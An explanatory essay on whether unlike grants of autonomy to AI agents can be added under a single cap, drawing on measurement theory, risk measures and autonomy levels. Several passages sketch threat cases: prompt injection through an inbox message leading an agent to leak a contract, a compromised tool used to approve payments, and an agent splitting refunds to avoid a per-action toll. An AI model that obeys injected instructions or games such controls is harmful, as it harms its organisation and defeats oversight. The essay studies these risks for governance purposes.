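# Adding up unlike grants of AI autonomy under a single cap

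## What is granted to an AI agent, and what a single cap would require

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, often over many steps, in pursuit of a goal a person has given it. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle correspondence. A team usually starts with a narrow version and then widens it, for example by giving the agent a longer memory, another tool, or permission to skip some approvals. A *grant* is one change that lets an agent do more, or do it with less human involvement.

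A *cap* is an upper limit on a measured total. Organisations cap spending and working hours, each of which has a single unit. Grants to an AI agent, such as a longer memory and a new email tool, have no common unit, so a cap on their total requires a measure that allows them to be added. That measure must also withstand challenges from people who want a larger allowance than the cap gives them.

### How an agent works

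The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites both OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. An agent's components are easier to agree on. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, lists a model, instructions, memory, planning, tools and the protocols that connect them, plus controls and logs.

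The model chooses the next step by writing text. If a user asks the model to find a free hour on Thursday, it writes a request to call the calendar tool. A program around the model, the *harness*, runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another request or an answer. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this cycle as gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome.

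Nearly everything a company can grant an agent is part of the harness. The harness holds the list of tools and the permissions for each one, such as whether a mail tool can only read messages or also send them. It also holds the memory, since a language model by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next. With *persistent memory*, the harness saves information from one session and makes it available in later ones. The harness can also pause before a tool call and show a *confirmation prompt*, which asks a person to approve the action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file.

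Another control, the *sandbox*, isolates the tools so that they cannot reach other systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* rates sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Finally, in *background execution*, the harness can start the cycle on a schedule or a trigger, such as an arriving message, with no user watching.

### Autonomy, capability and risk

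*Autonomy* is how far an agent acts without human involvement, *capability* is what it can do, and *risk* is the harm it may cause. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make separately from capability. An agent running unsupervised in the background all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but very little capability, while one that consults its user as it goes can have many tools and little autonomy.

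IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. Risk depends on both, in no fixed proportion. IMDA sorts an agent's features by which of the two they affect. More autonomy makes behaviour less predictable, so it raises likelihood. Permission to modify data raises impact, especially if nobody can undo the change. Access to external systems is listed under both, because data can leak out through it and hostile instructions can come in.

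Two equally capable systems can therefore pose very different risks, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) uses this to justify tighter access rules for the more autonomous one. Conversely, agents with different levels of autonomy can pose similar risks. *Levels of Autonomy* compares an agent that can earn revenue unaided with one that needs a single click of approval to do so, and the risk is about the same if the user will click.

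The phrase "a cap on autonomy" is ambiguous. Taken literally, it limits unsupervised action, so a calculator left running all night would use up much of the allowance. But most people who want a cap are presumably worried about harm, and they see autonomy as one of several factors in it.

### Why anyone wants a total

Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), tells organisations to deploy agents incrementally and keep them to low-risk tasks. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that it also recommends increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. This advice is sensible for each step, but it leads to a long series of small approvals, and whoever signs the latest one looks only at that one.

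The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates the permissions only at first deployment. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. A review of the tool alone would have found little to object to, because the weakness lies in the combination of the tool and the agent's access. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues more generally that each permission in a chain can look innocuous while the whole configuration carries a risk that reviewing permissions one by one misses.

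Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. By the same count, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, because they let the agent run any code it writes in a language such as Python. Most of these users probably wrote the rules to stop the prompts, not because they had decided that an AI system should be able to run arbitrary code on their machine.

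Old grants also tend to stay. *CreepScope* (2026) defines *privilege creep* as authority that an agent keeps after last using it, where a later compromised step can still reach it even though every earlier action was allowed. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys, only 72 touch on authority, and almost none offer a way to revoke a permission dynamically or let it expire with age. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that most of the five commercial agents it covers let users edit or withdraw what they have granted, but few of the 21 research papers and open-source systems do.

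With a cap on the total, the organisation could refuse a fifth small request that would exceed it, even though that request might be as harmless as the first four. A *budget*, a cap that successive grants or actions use up, can also encourage people to give permissions back. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a budget that refills. An agent has baseline permissions and draws on the budget to lease extra ones temporarily. When the lease ends or the budget runs out, the agent returns to the baseline.

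Instead of calculating a total, reviewers could judge an agent's whole configuration afresh before each grant. That takes more time and skill, and it leaves a manager with forty agents no easy way to compare them.

### One agent and its four grants

For example, a company might give one of its managers an AI office assistant. At first it has two read-only tools for mail and calendar, asks before every action, keeps its memory for one session, and runs only while the manager is present. Over some months the company approves four grants.

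| Grant | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Lasts one session | Persists across sessions |
| Email | Two read-only tools | A third tool sends email outside the organisation |
| Prompts | The agent asks before every action | No prompt for actions labelled routine; a person reviews the log daily |
| Background | Runs only while the user is present | Runs on a schedule, with nobody watching |

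Each grant is easy to defend. The memory grant saves the manager from repeating preferences, and the email grant lets the agent answer suppliers. The prompts grant spares the manager a few dozen clicks a day, and the background grant lets the agent have the inbox sorted by morning.

The grants also differ in kind. The email grant adds an action, while the prompts grant changes who checks the agent's work and when, so a reviewer who opens the log at five in the afternoon learns only then of a mistake made at nine. The background grant removes the person who might have noticed something odd on the screen. The memory grant changes neither the tools nor the supervision, but IMDA says persistent memory raises risk when an agent handles sensitive data, because the agent can then store that data across sessions.

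How much a grant adds depends on the other grants. Suppose an outsider sends the manager a message containing hidden instructions for the agent (*prompt injection*). At the start, the agent might be fooled, but it can't send anything out, and the manager sees every step. With all four grants, it can read the message at night, keep the instruction in memory, and send a contract to a stranger the next evening. The same IMDA guidance contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, where errors can be fixed by rescheduling, with one that emails outside parties, where errors can't be undone.

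Even a single grant has no fixed size. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one confirmation prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was comparing these people with an automated check in its own product, and they were not working on code they cared about, so the figures may not carry over to an office. The pattern is still plausible, and it matters for measurement because dropping prompts removes a real safeguard if a manager reads them, but almost none if the manager approves everything.

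How broadly a company defines "routine" matters just as much. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) supports default standing permissions for routine tasks that are low in criticality and highly reversible. Reading the calendar fits that description, but sending email outside the company does not. A company that lists such email as routine makes a much larger grant under the same name.

### Six tests for a measure

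A number can describe an agent well enough for a presentation but still be useless as the quantity a cap limits. Six tests show whether a number is suitable for a cap.

A measure passes the *ordering* test if it ranks agents sensibly. Opinions will differ on close cases, but the office assistant with all four grants clearly should not score below the same assistant with none. Simple formulas can fail on cases nearly as clear. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a scheme for banks, describes a read-only document indexer with sixty tools. Multiplying the indexer's impact rating by its autonomy rating and adding a weight for each tool gives a score of 32. The same formula gives 29 to the agent that values collateral in the paper's simulated inventory, though the paper rates that agent's potential impact at 7 out of 10 and the indexer's at 2.

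Under the *combination* test, a measure must include a rule for combining grants. Adding is one of many possible rules, and it needs justification. Parisel, for instance, attaches sensitivity labels to parts of a company's systems and merges them without adding. One confidentiality label and the matching integrity label (for protection against tampering) each carry a multiplier of 1.35, and merging them gives 1.50. Merging two copies of the confidentiality label still gives 1.35.

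*Coverage* means that the measure registers every kind of grant. On a ladder built around the user's role, such as the one in *Levels of Autonomy*, the email grant doesn't change the agent's level as long as the manager still approves each action. The essay handles new tools separately from the ladder, through a certificate that lapses when the agent's tools change. Under a cap, this gap would matter because a grant that the measure misses uses none of the allowance, and teams that are short of allowance will find the gap.

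*Repackaging* means changing how permissions are bundled or described without changing what the agent can do. The measure should stay the same under repackaging, but a plain count of tools can change. Merging the assistant's mail reader and calendar reader into one "office data" tool lowers the count from two to one. In the extreme case, the computer-use tool counts as one tool even though it lets an agent do whatever a person can do with a screen and a browser. Similarly, a Python rule in Claude Code is one line in a settings file but covers nearly every command. Anthropic's automated mode now ignores such rules for this reason.

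The *outside check* is whether someone outside the organisation could verify the number. At present outsiders have little information to work with. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented the technical and safety features of thirty deployed agents, and the index's website reports that developers share far more about product features than about safety. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. By publication 23% had replied, and only four of the thirty sent substantive comments. *Levels of Autonomy* proposes a more direct route, in which the developer gives a third party a working copy of the agent to test privately.

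The last requirement is that the number not depend on *self-rating*, meaning ratings by the party that wants the grant. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme, the owner of the business line assigns the impact rating, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. The countersignature helps, but the person who proposes the rating still wants the agent. IMDA's guidance includes a case with a more direct conflict of interest. Dayos, a company that sells an agent platform, scored its own internal IT tickets for severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human oversight before its own agent took them over, and 60% of tickets were placed in the fully automated tier. Those are mostly password resets and access requests, and the scores may well be right, but an outsider couldn't tell by checking the arithmetic.

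### The candidates

Five kinds of measure are available. *Autonomy levels* place an agent on an ordered scale of human involvement, usually with about five levels. *Risk-weighted scores* combine weighted ratings of several features of an agent. *Permission counts* tally tools, permissions or prompts, with or without weights. *Expected loss* multiplies the probability of each failure by the loss it would cause and adds up the results. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), which treats autonomy as a privilege that each task draws down, places expected loss alongside computing cost and human attention. *Multi-part budgets* replace the single total with separate limits, each of which must hold. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets six such limits, which cover such things as irreversible effects, the number of times one agent may delegate to another, and computing cost.

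## When unlike quantities can be added: the theory of measurement

Most of these candidates assign a number to each feature of an agent, or to each grant, and add up the numbers. Any numbers can be added, but whether the total describes anything depends on what each number represents. Psychologists and physicists argued about this long before anyone wanted to cap an AI agent.

### Ratings that only give an order

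In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured. Its 19 members debated for seven years and still disagreed at the end. One of them held that a law about the strength of sensations was meaningless until someone defined "the concept of addition as applied to sensation". The committee had used a loudness scale from a Harvard laboratory as its test case, and Stevens, the psychologist behind that scale, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He defined measurement broadly, as the assignment of numerals to things according to a rule, and sorted scales by how much the numerals could change without making the scale unfit for its purpose.

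| Scale | Changes that do no damage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any swap of one label for another | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | A new unit and a new zero | Celsius and Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | A new unit only | Length and weight |

An *ordinal scale* ranks things but does not measure the differences between them. Autonomy levels are ordinal. Level 4 means less human involvement than level 3, but the definitions do not establish that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 1 to 2.

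Suppose a company rates every agent from 1 to 3 on tools, supervision and memory, with 3 the most permissive. One agent is unsupervised but has few tools and a short memory, so it scores 1, 3 and 1. Another scores 2, 2 and 2. Their totals are 5 and 6, so the unsupervised agent counts less toward a cap. But on an ordinal scale, 3 means only "more permissive than 2". If the company had used 5 instead of 3 for the top level, every rating would still be in the right order, but the totals would be 7 and 6. Under a cap of 6, both agents pass with the old numbers and the unsupervised one fails with the new ones, although neither agent has changed.

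Stevens noticed the same trouble in psychologists' averages. He wrote that the mean of a set of ordinal ratings is wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale differ in size. He still accepted such means because they often led to fruitful results, but he asked for caution about the conclusions. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the reasoning behind his rule. Inches and centimetres represent length equally well, so a conclusion that depends on which unit is used is about the labels rather than the lengths.

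Statisticians have disputed the rule for decades. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected that people still used the typology as if nobody had criticised it and data analysis had stood still since the 1940s. They may well be right about exploring data, since an analyst who averages ratings and sees a pattern can check it another way. A cap leaves less room for error because it is used to refuse one team and approve another, and the refused team can propose new labels that preserve the order just as well as the old ones.

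A scale with equal steps wouldn't be enough for a cap either. On an interval scale the zero is a convention, and the total for a set of grants depends on where the zero is set. If one agent has four grants rated 1 each and another has two rated 3 each, their totals are 4 and 6. An interval scale permits adding 2 to every rating, which changes the totals to 12 and 10 and reverses their order. Comparing agents with different numbers of grants therefore requires a ratio scale, on which zero means that a grant adds nothing.

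### Finding an additive scale from order alone

Lengths are easy to add because a person can lay two rods end to end and measure the result. Someone can also give an agent both a tool and a longer memory, but no instrument can measure their combined size. Stevens thought people overstated the importance of physically combining things. He pointed out that someone with three suitably built balances could make a whole set of standard weights without ever placing two of them in the same pan.

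In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a general method for such cases, *additive conjoint measurement*. (The economist Gérard Debreu had reached a similar result in 1960.) The method applies when two unlike attributes jointly produce a third thing, as tools and prompts together affect harm. Reviewers only have to say which of two combinations is worse, not how harmful each one is. If their answers meet certain conditions, each tool and each prompt can be given a number so that the sums reproduce the whole ranking. Tools and prompts then share one additive scale.

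For the office assistant, suppose that reviewers rank nine versions from 1, the least harmful, to 9, the most harmful:

| Tools | Asks before every action | Asks before non-routine actions | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads mail and calendar | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Also deletes mail | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Also sends mail outside | 5 | 6 | 9 |

*Independence* requires that the tools rank in the same order whatever the prompts, and that the prompts rank in the same order whatever the tools. Here the ranks rise down every column and along every row, so independence holds.

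*Double cancellation* is a condition on trade-offs. For the assistant that only reads and always asks, relaxing the prompts to non-routine actions (rank 3) is worse than adding the delete tool (rank 2). For the version that also deletes and asks before non-routine actions, removing the remaining prompts (rank 8) is worse than adding the sending tool (rank 6). Double cancellation then requires both relaxations together to be worse than both tools together. They are, since the assistant that only reads and never asks has rank 7, and the one with every tool that always asks has rank 5. Values of 0, 1 and 4 for the tools and 0, 2 and 7 for the prompts give sums in the same order as the ranks.

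But an assistant that can only read does little damage even when nobody approves its actions, and a sensible reviewer might move it from seventh place down to fifth. No other pair of versions changes its order:

| Tools | Asks before every action | Asks before non-routine actions | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads mail and calendar | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Also deletes mail | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Also sends mail outside | 6 | 7 | 9 |

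Independence still holds, and each relaxation still outweighs its tool (3 against 2, and 8 against 7), but both relaxations together now rank below both tools together (5 against 6). No weights can reproduce this order. If the gap between the first two prompt settings exceeds the gap between the first two tool sets, and the next prompt gap exceeds the next tool gap, then the two prompt gaps must add up to more than the two tool gaps. One reasonable judgement about one cell has ruled out every additive scale, and a reviewer who checked only the rows and columns would not have noticed.

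Independence can fail too, as with a tool that sends email and one that runs shell commands in a sandbox. If the agent asks before every action, the shell tool may be riskier, because a manager can read the emails but probably can't make sense of the commands. If the agent acts without asking, the email tool may be riskier, because the sandbox still contains the commands but nothing contains the emails.

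A quantity is *additive* if the total for several grants equals the sum of their separate values. Some quantities that aren't additive become additive on a different scale. If risk is likelihood times impact, it isn't additive, because a change that triples the likelihood adds far more risk to a powerful agent than to a weak one. The logarithm of risk is additive, and capping the sum of the logarithms caps the product. This helps within a single agent, but a manager with forty agents wants to add up their harms, and the harms of different agents don't combine by adding logarithms.

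Psychologists have made limited use of the method, partly because the mathematics is demanding and partly because people's rankings contain errors, which the original conditions don't allow for. Later statistical versions allow for some error. An organisation could run such a test on its own reviewers fairly easily, and a clear failure would save it from arguing about weights.

### Harm that needs a combination

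Some harm comes only from a combination of permissions, and changing the units can't make such permissions add up correctly. Suppose an agent that can read private data but can't send messages does no harm, and neither does an agent that can send messages but can't read private data. An agent with both permissions can leak the data. Now suppose the sums of some weights ranked these agents correctly by harm. Adding the reading permission to an agent with neither leaves its harm unchanged, so the weight for reading must be zero. Adding it to an agent that can send messages raises the harm, so the same weight must be more than zero. This is a contradiction, so no such weights exist.

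A cap only has to allow harmless sets of permissions and block harmful ones; it doesn't have to measure harm exactly. For one dangerous pair, this can be done by giving each permission in the pair a weight of 1 and setting the cap at 1. The method can fail when there are two dangerous pairs. Suppose that reading contracts and sending email together allow a leak, and that adding suppliers and paying invoices together allow a fraud. Suppose also that reading contracts and adding suppliers are harmless together, as are sending email and paying invoices. Blocking both dangerous pairs requires the four weights to add up to more than twice the cap, but allowing both harmless pairs requires the same four weights to add up to no more than twice the cap. Whatever weights the organisation picks, its cap will therefore either permit a dangerous pair or block a harmless one.

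Most organisations would rather block a harmless set of grants than allow a harmful one, and additive weights can reliably err on that side. If each grant's weight is high enough, the total for any set of grants is at least as large as the harm that set can do. Such weights always exist if no set of grants can do more harm than all the grants together, because the organisation can give each grant a weight equal to the harm an agent holding all of them could do.

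Even the best possible weights can greatly overstate harm. Take *m* tools that read private data and *m* tools that send messages, and suppose any reading tool together with any sending tool does harm of 1. More tools add no harm, since the same data leaks either way. The weights of each such pair must sum to at least 1, so if all tools have the same weight, that weight is at least one half. The full set of 2*m* tools then has a total weight of at least *m*, while its true harm is 1. Uneven weights don't help, because the tools can be sorted into *m* separate pairs, each with a total weight of at least 1. With ten tools of each kind, the total is at least ten times the true harm. If an organisation sets the cap just below 1 to rule out any leak, weights of one half permit only one tool, although an agent with all ten reading tools and no sending tool can't leak anything.

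Charging each grant only for the harm it adds to the existing configuration removes the overcharge, but it makes each grant's charge depend on the order of approval. Suppose that the assistant's email grant alone would cause an expected loss of $200 a year, the prompts grant alone $100, and both together $600. The *interaction*, the difference between the grants' combined effect and the sum of their separate effects, is $300. If the company approves the email grant first, that grant is charged $200 and the prompts grant $400. In the opposite order, the prompts grant is charged $100 and the email grant $500. Both orders total $600. If different teams request the grants, the second team is charged for the interaction, so each has a reason to ask first.

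Averaging over all the orders gives $350 for email and $250 for prompts. Lloyd Shapley proposed this kind of average in 1953 for dividing joint gains among partners. To compute it, the company has to know the harm of every combination of grants. Four grants have 16 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. A fifth grant would also change the prices of the first four. By then the company already knows the harm of the whole configuration, which is the number it wanted, and the prices only divide that harm among the grants.

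### The theorem that safety is not compositional

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns the leak example into a theorem. In this model, an agent has a set of capabilities, and rules specify which capabilities together enable another. To find everything the agent can reach, one adds the capabilities that its current ones enable and repeats until nothing new appears. In an invented travel-booking example, an agent is granted two capabilities, understanding a request and looking up the customer's profile, but can reach twelve, including issuing a flight reservation, so counting only its grants would understate what it can do.

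A set of capabilities is safe if no forbidden capability is within its reach. The theorem is that combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one. The smallest example has three capabilities, *u*, *v* and *f*, where *f* is forbidden, and one rule, that *u* and *v* together enable *f*. An agent with only *u* or only *v* can't reach *f*, but an agent with both can. If every rule had a single precondition, anything within reach of the combined set would already be within reach of one of its parts. The problem therefore comes entirely from rules that require more than one capability, and better checks on the separate parts can't remove it.

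Spera concedes that security engineers have studied this phenomenon for decades as privilege escalation. The theorem still gives a formal basis for Parisel's warning about reviewing permissions one by one. Steps that need several capabilities at once are also common in ordinary work, appearing in 42.6% of 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks. Most of those steps were presumably harmless, like a price comparison that needs both a flight search and a hotel search, so the figure isn't a rate of dangerous combinations.

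In the same model, every subset of a safe set is safe, so a configuration is unsafe exactly when it contains one of the smallest unsafe sets. Listing all of these sets can take impractically long in the worst case, but an organisation has to do it only once for a given set of rules, and checking a new grant against the list is quick. One limitation is that an extra capability never makes an agent safer in this model, so a tool that restores deleted files would count as neutral at best.

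The list can be no better than the rules behind it, and Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show why those rules may be incomplete. They treat an agent as a language model that can ask a general-purpose computer to run programs. One of their agents runs a program and, if that program ever finishes, asks to run a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether the first program will finish. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves for every program. If memory and running time are limited, the question can be answered in principle, but answering it can take an impractical amount of computation. Franco and Gershenson also find that agents that can each be proved safe alone may behave unsafely in a group.

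These are worst-case results about agents that the proofs construct to be unpredictable. They don't stop anyone from listing what an assistant can do with a calendar reader, a mail reader and a sending tool. They matter when a grant lets the agent run any code it writes, as the Python rules in Claude Code do, because nobody can then be sure of having listed everything the agent can do.

### What does add: expected loss, action by action

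Money lost is measured on a ratio scale. By linearity of expectation, the expected total loss from a series of actions equals the sum of their separate expected losses, even when the actions influence one another. To make the sum useful for a budget, one estimates each action's expected loss given everything that has happened before it, so that the estimates include the interactions.

For example, suppose the office assistant finds a message from an unknown sender in the inbox on one night in ten. One in a hundred of those messages contains hidden instructions, the assistant obeys one in ten of these, and a leaked contract costs the company $50,000. If the assistant sends an email after reading such a message, the expected loss from that email is 0.01 × 0.1 × $50,000, or $50. On other nights the same email costs nothing. Averaged over all nights, the emails cost $5 each, which is the expected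 loss per night. Neither reading mail nor sending it has a fixed price here, yet the total is right and there is no interaction left to explain.

Grants could be priced in the same way, each given the grants before it, but that is the calculation that made the email grant cost $200 or $500. The order of grants is an accident of who filed a request when. Actions happen in one order, and the price of an email should depend on what the agent read before sending it, so the budget should apply to actions instead of grants. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about how much published statistics reveal about any one person, has a comparable theorem, which says that the privacy losses from successive releases add up to a bound on the total.

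Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) build a budget of this kind in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*. They calculate a cost for each step from the user's request, everything the agent has seen and produced so far, and the cost already run up. They subtract that cost from one budget for the whole task, so a risky early step leaves less for later ones. The cost comes partly from rules about the tool call, such as whether its arguments contain personal data or point to an outside address, and partly from a second scorer that rates how risky the step looks in context. The argument about relabelled rungs applies to that rating too, so the costs of the steps add correctly only to the extent that ten points stand for twice the loss of five.

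Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, borrows from insurance instead. Before an action runs, the system around the agent calculates a toll, which is the action's extra risk compared with a safe alternative that the contract fixes in advance. For a large refund, the alternative is a draft that waits for a person's approval. If the toll is no more than what remains of a reserve, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the system carries out the alternative or passes the request to a person.

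A companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), defines the toll given the history so far. It states that the toll has a definite value only after somebody has chosen five ingredients, including the safe alternative, the agent's assumed later behaviour and the measure of risk. The toll is also never negative, so an agent can't regain allowance by taking actions that reduce risk.

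An agent can also repackage an action by splitting it into several. Chen treats refunds below a fixed limit as pre-approved and charges them nothing, so under that rule alone an agent could pay out a large sum in small refunds. Chen points to a proof that splitting gives no advantage within a single *underwriting boundary*, a unit that the contract defines, such as one company over a rolling period. The proof doesn't cover work spread over two such units.

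The larger difficulty is estimation. Adding expected losses gives an exact total if each one is right, but a real company would find it very hard to pin down a figure like the "one in a hundred" in the example. Attackers also adapt, so last year's rate may be a poor guide. A manager can only forecast the loss from the email grant, because it depends on what the agent does with that grant.

### Rare, extreme losses

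Even a correct expected loss can be the wrong thing to cap. Pan and colleagues point out that most runs of an agent lose almost nothing and a few lose a great deal, so the average can stay small even when the worst losses are very large. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $50, but few companies would treat the two as equivalent. The natural alternative is to cap a *tail measure*, a number that describes the worst outcomes.

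Tail measures need not add, and adding *value at risk*, the one banks long relied on, can be badly misleading. Value at risk at 95% is the loss that an activity will stay within on 95% of occasions. If two independent overnight jobs each have a 4% chance of losing $100,000 and otherwise lose nothing, each has a value at risk of zero, because it loses nothing on 96% of nights. But the chance that at least one of them loses money is 7.84%, which is more than 5%, so their combined value at risk is $100,000. A company that checked each job against its own limit would see no risk. Expected loss does add, from $4,000 for each job to $8,000 for both.

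*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) gives four properties a measure of financial risk should have. A position that does at least as well in every outcome must not count as riskier. Adding cash must reduce the risk by the amount of the cash, and doubling a position must double its risk. The property that matters for caps is *subadditivity*, which requires the risk of two positions together to be no more than the sum of their separate risks. Value at risk violates it, as the two jobs show. Heath, in a talk also titled *Coherent Measures of Risk*, concluded that a firm using value at risk can't divide an overall limit among its activities.

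*Expected shortfall*, the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, has all four properties. It is $80,000 for each of the two jobs and $103,200 for both together. Adding the separate figures gives $160,000, which overstates the combined risk, so a company could divide an overall limit between the jobs and know that the total stays within it.

That guarantee applies when combining the activities doesn't change the losses from each. It can fail when banks merge. If a risky bank merges with one that has borrowed heavily from other banks, a loss in the risky half can now bring down the other half's lenders, so the merged bank is more dangerous than the two were apart. Grants to an agent often interact in the same way, since the email grant changes the harm a hostile message in the inbox can cause. Subadditivity is therefore a reasonable assumption for two separate jobs but a bad one for two permissions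 held by the same agent.

A budget that an agent spends step by step also needs *time consistency*, which means that if one course of action is certain to look no riskier than another tomorrow, it must look no riskier today. Without this, the system could approve each step against the remaining reserve and still end up with a sequence it would have refused at the outset. Chen gets time consistency by using entropic measures, which lack the doubling property on Artzner's list. Under such a measure, doubling a potential loss can more than double the charge, so a reserve that comfortably covers a hundred small payments may not cover a single payment of the same total.

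## Autonomy levels and how consistently people assign them

A simpler way to limit an agent is to assign it an autonomy level and forbid levels above a set maximum. This requires no estimate of losses, but it can't produce a total, because levels are only ranked and can't be added. A maximum level could still achieve much of what a cap would, provided that the grants that matter raise an agent's level and that different people assign the same agent the same level.

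### Ladders for vehicles and robots

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank studied how people steer underwater vehicles remotely and described ten levels of autonomy. At the lowest level the operator does everything, and at the highest the computer decides everything and ignores the operator.

A single level is awkward for a machine that does several jobs. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore proposed deciding separately how far to automate gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own scale from manual to fully automatic. The office assistant could score high on the first two and low on the others if it sorted the manager's mail unaided but the manager still chose and sent every reply.

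Car regulators have mostly relied on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) standard J3016, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises. It runs from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car needs no driver anywhere. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 the car needs no driver under the conditions it is designed for. A level 3 car and a level 4 car might drive equally well on the same motorway, but their levels would still differ because the level 3 car relies on its driver to deal with trouble.

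*Autonomy Levels For Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework, volume II* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007), a report from the US standards agency NIST, rates robots and unmanned vehicles on three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity, and independence from people. Independence alone seemed insufficient, since a washing machine needs no attention during a cycle but people don't usually consider it highly autonomous.

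Each axis score is a weighted average of finer ratings, such as the share of time an operator spends interacting with the machine. NIST had no guidelines for choosing the weights, so for now it allowed only 0, for an irrelevant rating, and 1. An example in the same report nevertheless multiplies a score of 8 by a weight of 1.2, adds a score of 6 and divides by 2 to get 7.8. A true weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and come to about 7.1, whereas dividing by 2 with the same weights would give two scores of 10 an average of 11.

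Combining the three axes into one level went no better. The working group behind the framework greyed out the single number in its diagram because it was generally thought to oversimplify. An appendix offers one rule as a hypothesis, scoring each axis from 0 to 3 and adding the scores with equal weight. A machine that scores 2 on every axis totals 6, and so does one that scores 3 for mission, 3 for environment and 0 for independence. A cap on this total would treat the two alike, even though a person steers the second by remote control throughout.

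### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define each level by what the user does.

| Level | User's role | How the work is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks the user for preferences and feedback |
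| 4 | Approver | The agent returns only when it is stuck or needs consent to a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

Neighbouring levels can differ only slightly. An agent writing a report at level 3 might ask what the user wants the report to contain, while at level 4 it might pick a format and ask the user to approve it.

The office assistant starts at level 1 because the manager initiates every job and the assistant waits for consent to each action. Although the manager mostly approves actions, the assistant is not at level 4 ("approver"), which describes an agent that works alone until something stops it. From level 1, each grant has the following effect when given alone.

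| Grant | What changes for the manager | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Nothing | 1 |
| Email | Some approvals matter much more | 1 |
| Prompts | Only non-routine actions need approval | 4 |
| Background | The assistant is found waiting at its first prompt in the morning | 1 |

With all four grants the assistant is also at level 4. The prompts grant alone raises it three levels, and the other three grants don't change it. An assistant that can only read mail, forgets everything overnight and works while the manager watches has the same level as one that can email a contract to a stranger at midnight, as long as both skip the routine prompts. The level also stays the same as the company adds to its list of routine actions, until almost nothing is left to approve.

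A ceiling at level 3 would therefore rule out letting the harmless read-only assistant act without approval prompts, but it would allow an assistant with memory, email and background execution that still asked before every action. That makes sense only if the manager reads the prompts.

The background grant is the strangest omission. The essay counts running unsupervised as autonomy, but the five roles describe what users do when an agent turns to them and barely cover whether anyone is present.

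### Certificates for a level

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose *autonomy certificates*, partly because tools matter. A certificate states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification (the model, prompts and tools) and its environment. The developer submits a working copy of the agent to an outside body, which could be a government institute or a non-profit evaluator such as METR. The developer also submits an *autonomy case*, a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The outside body runs its own tests before issuing a certificate.

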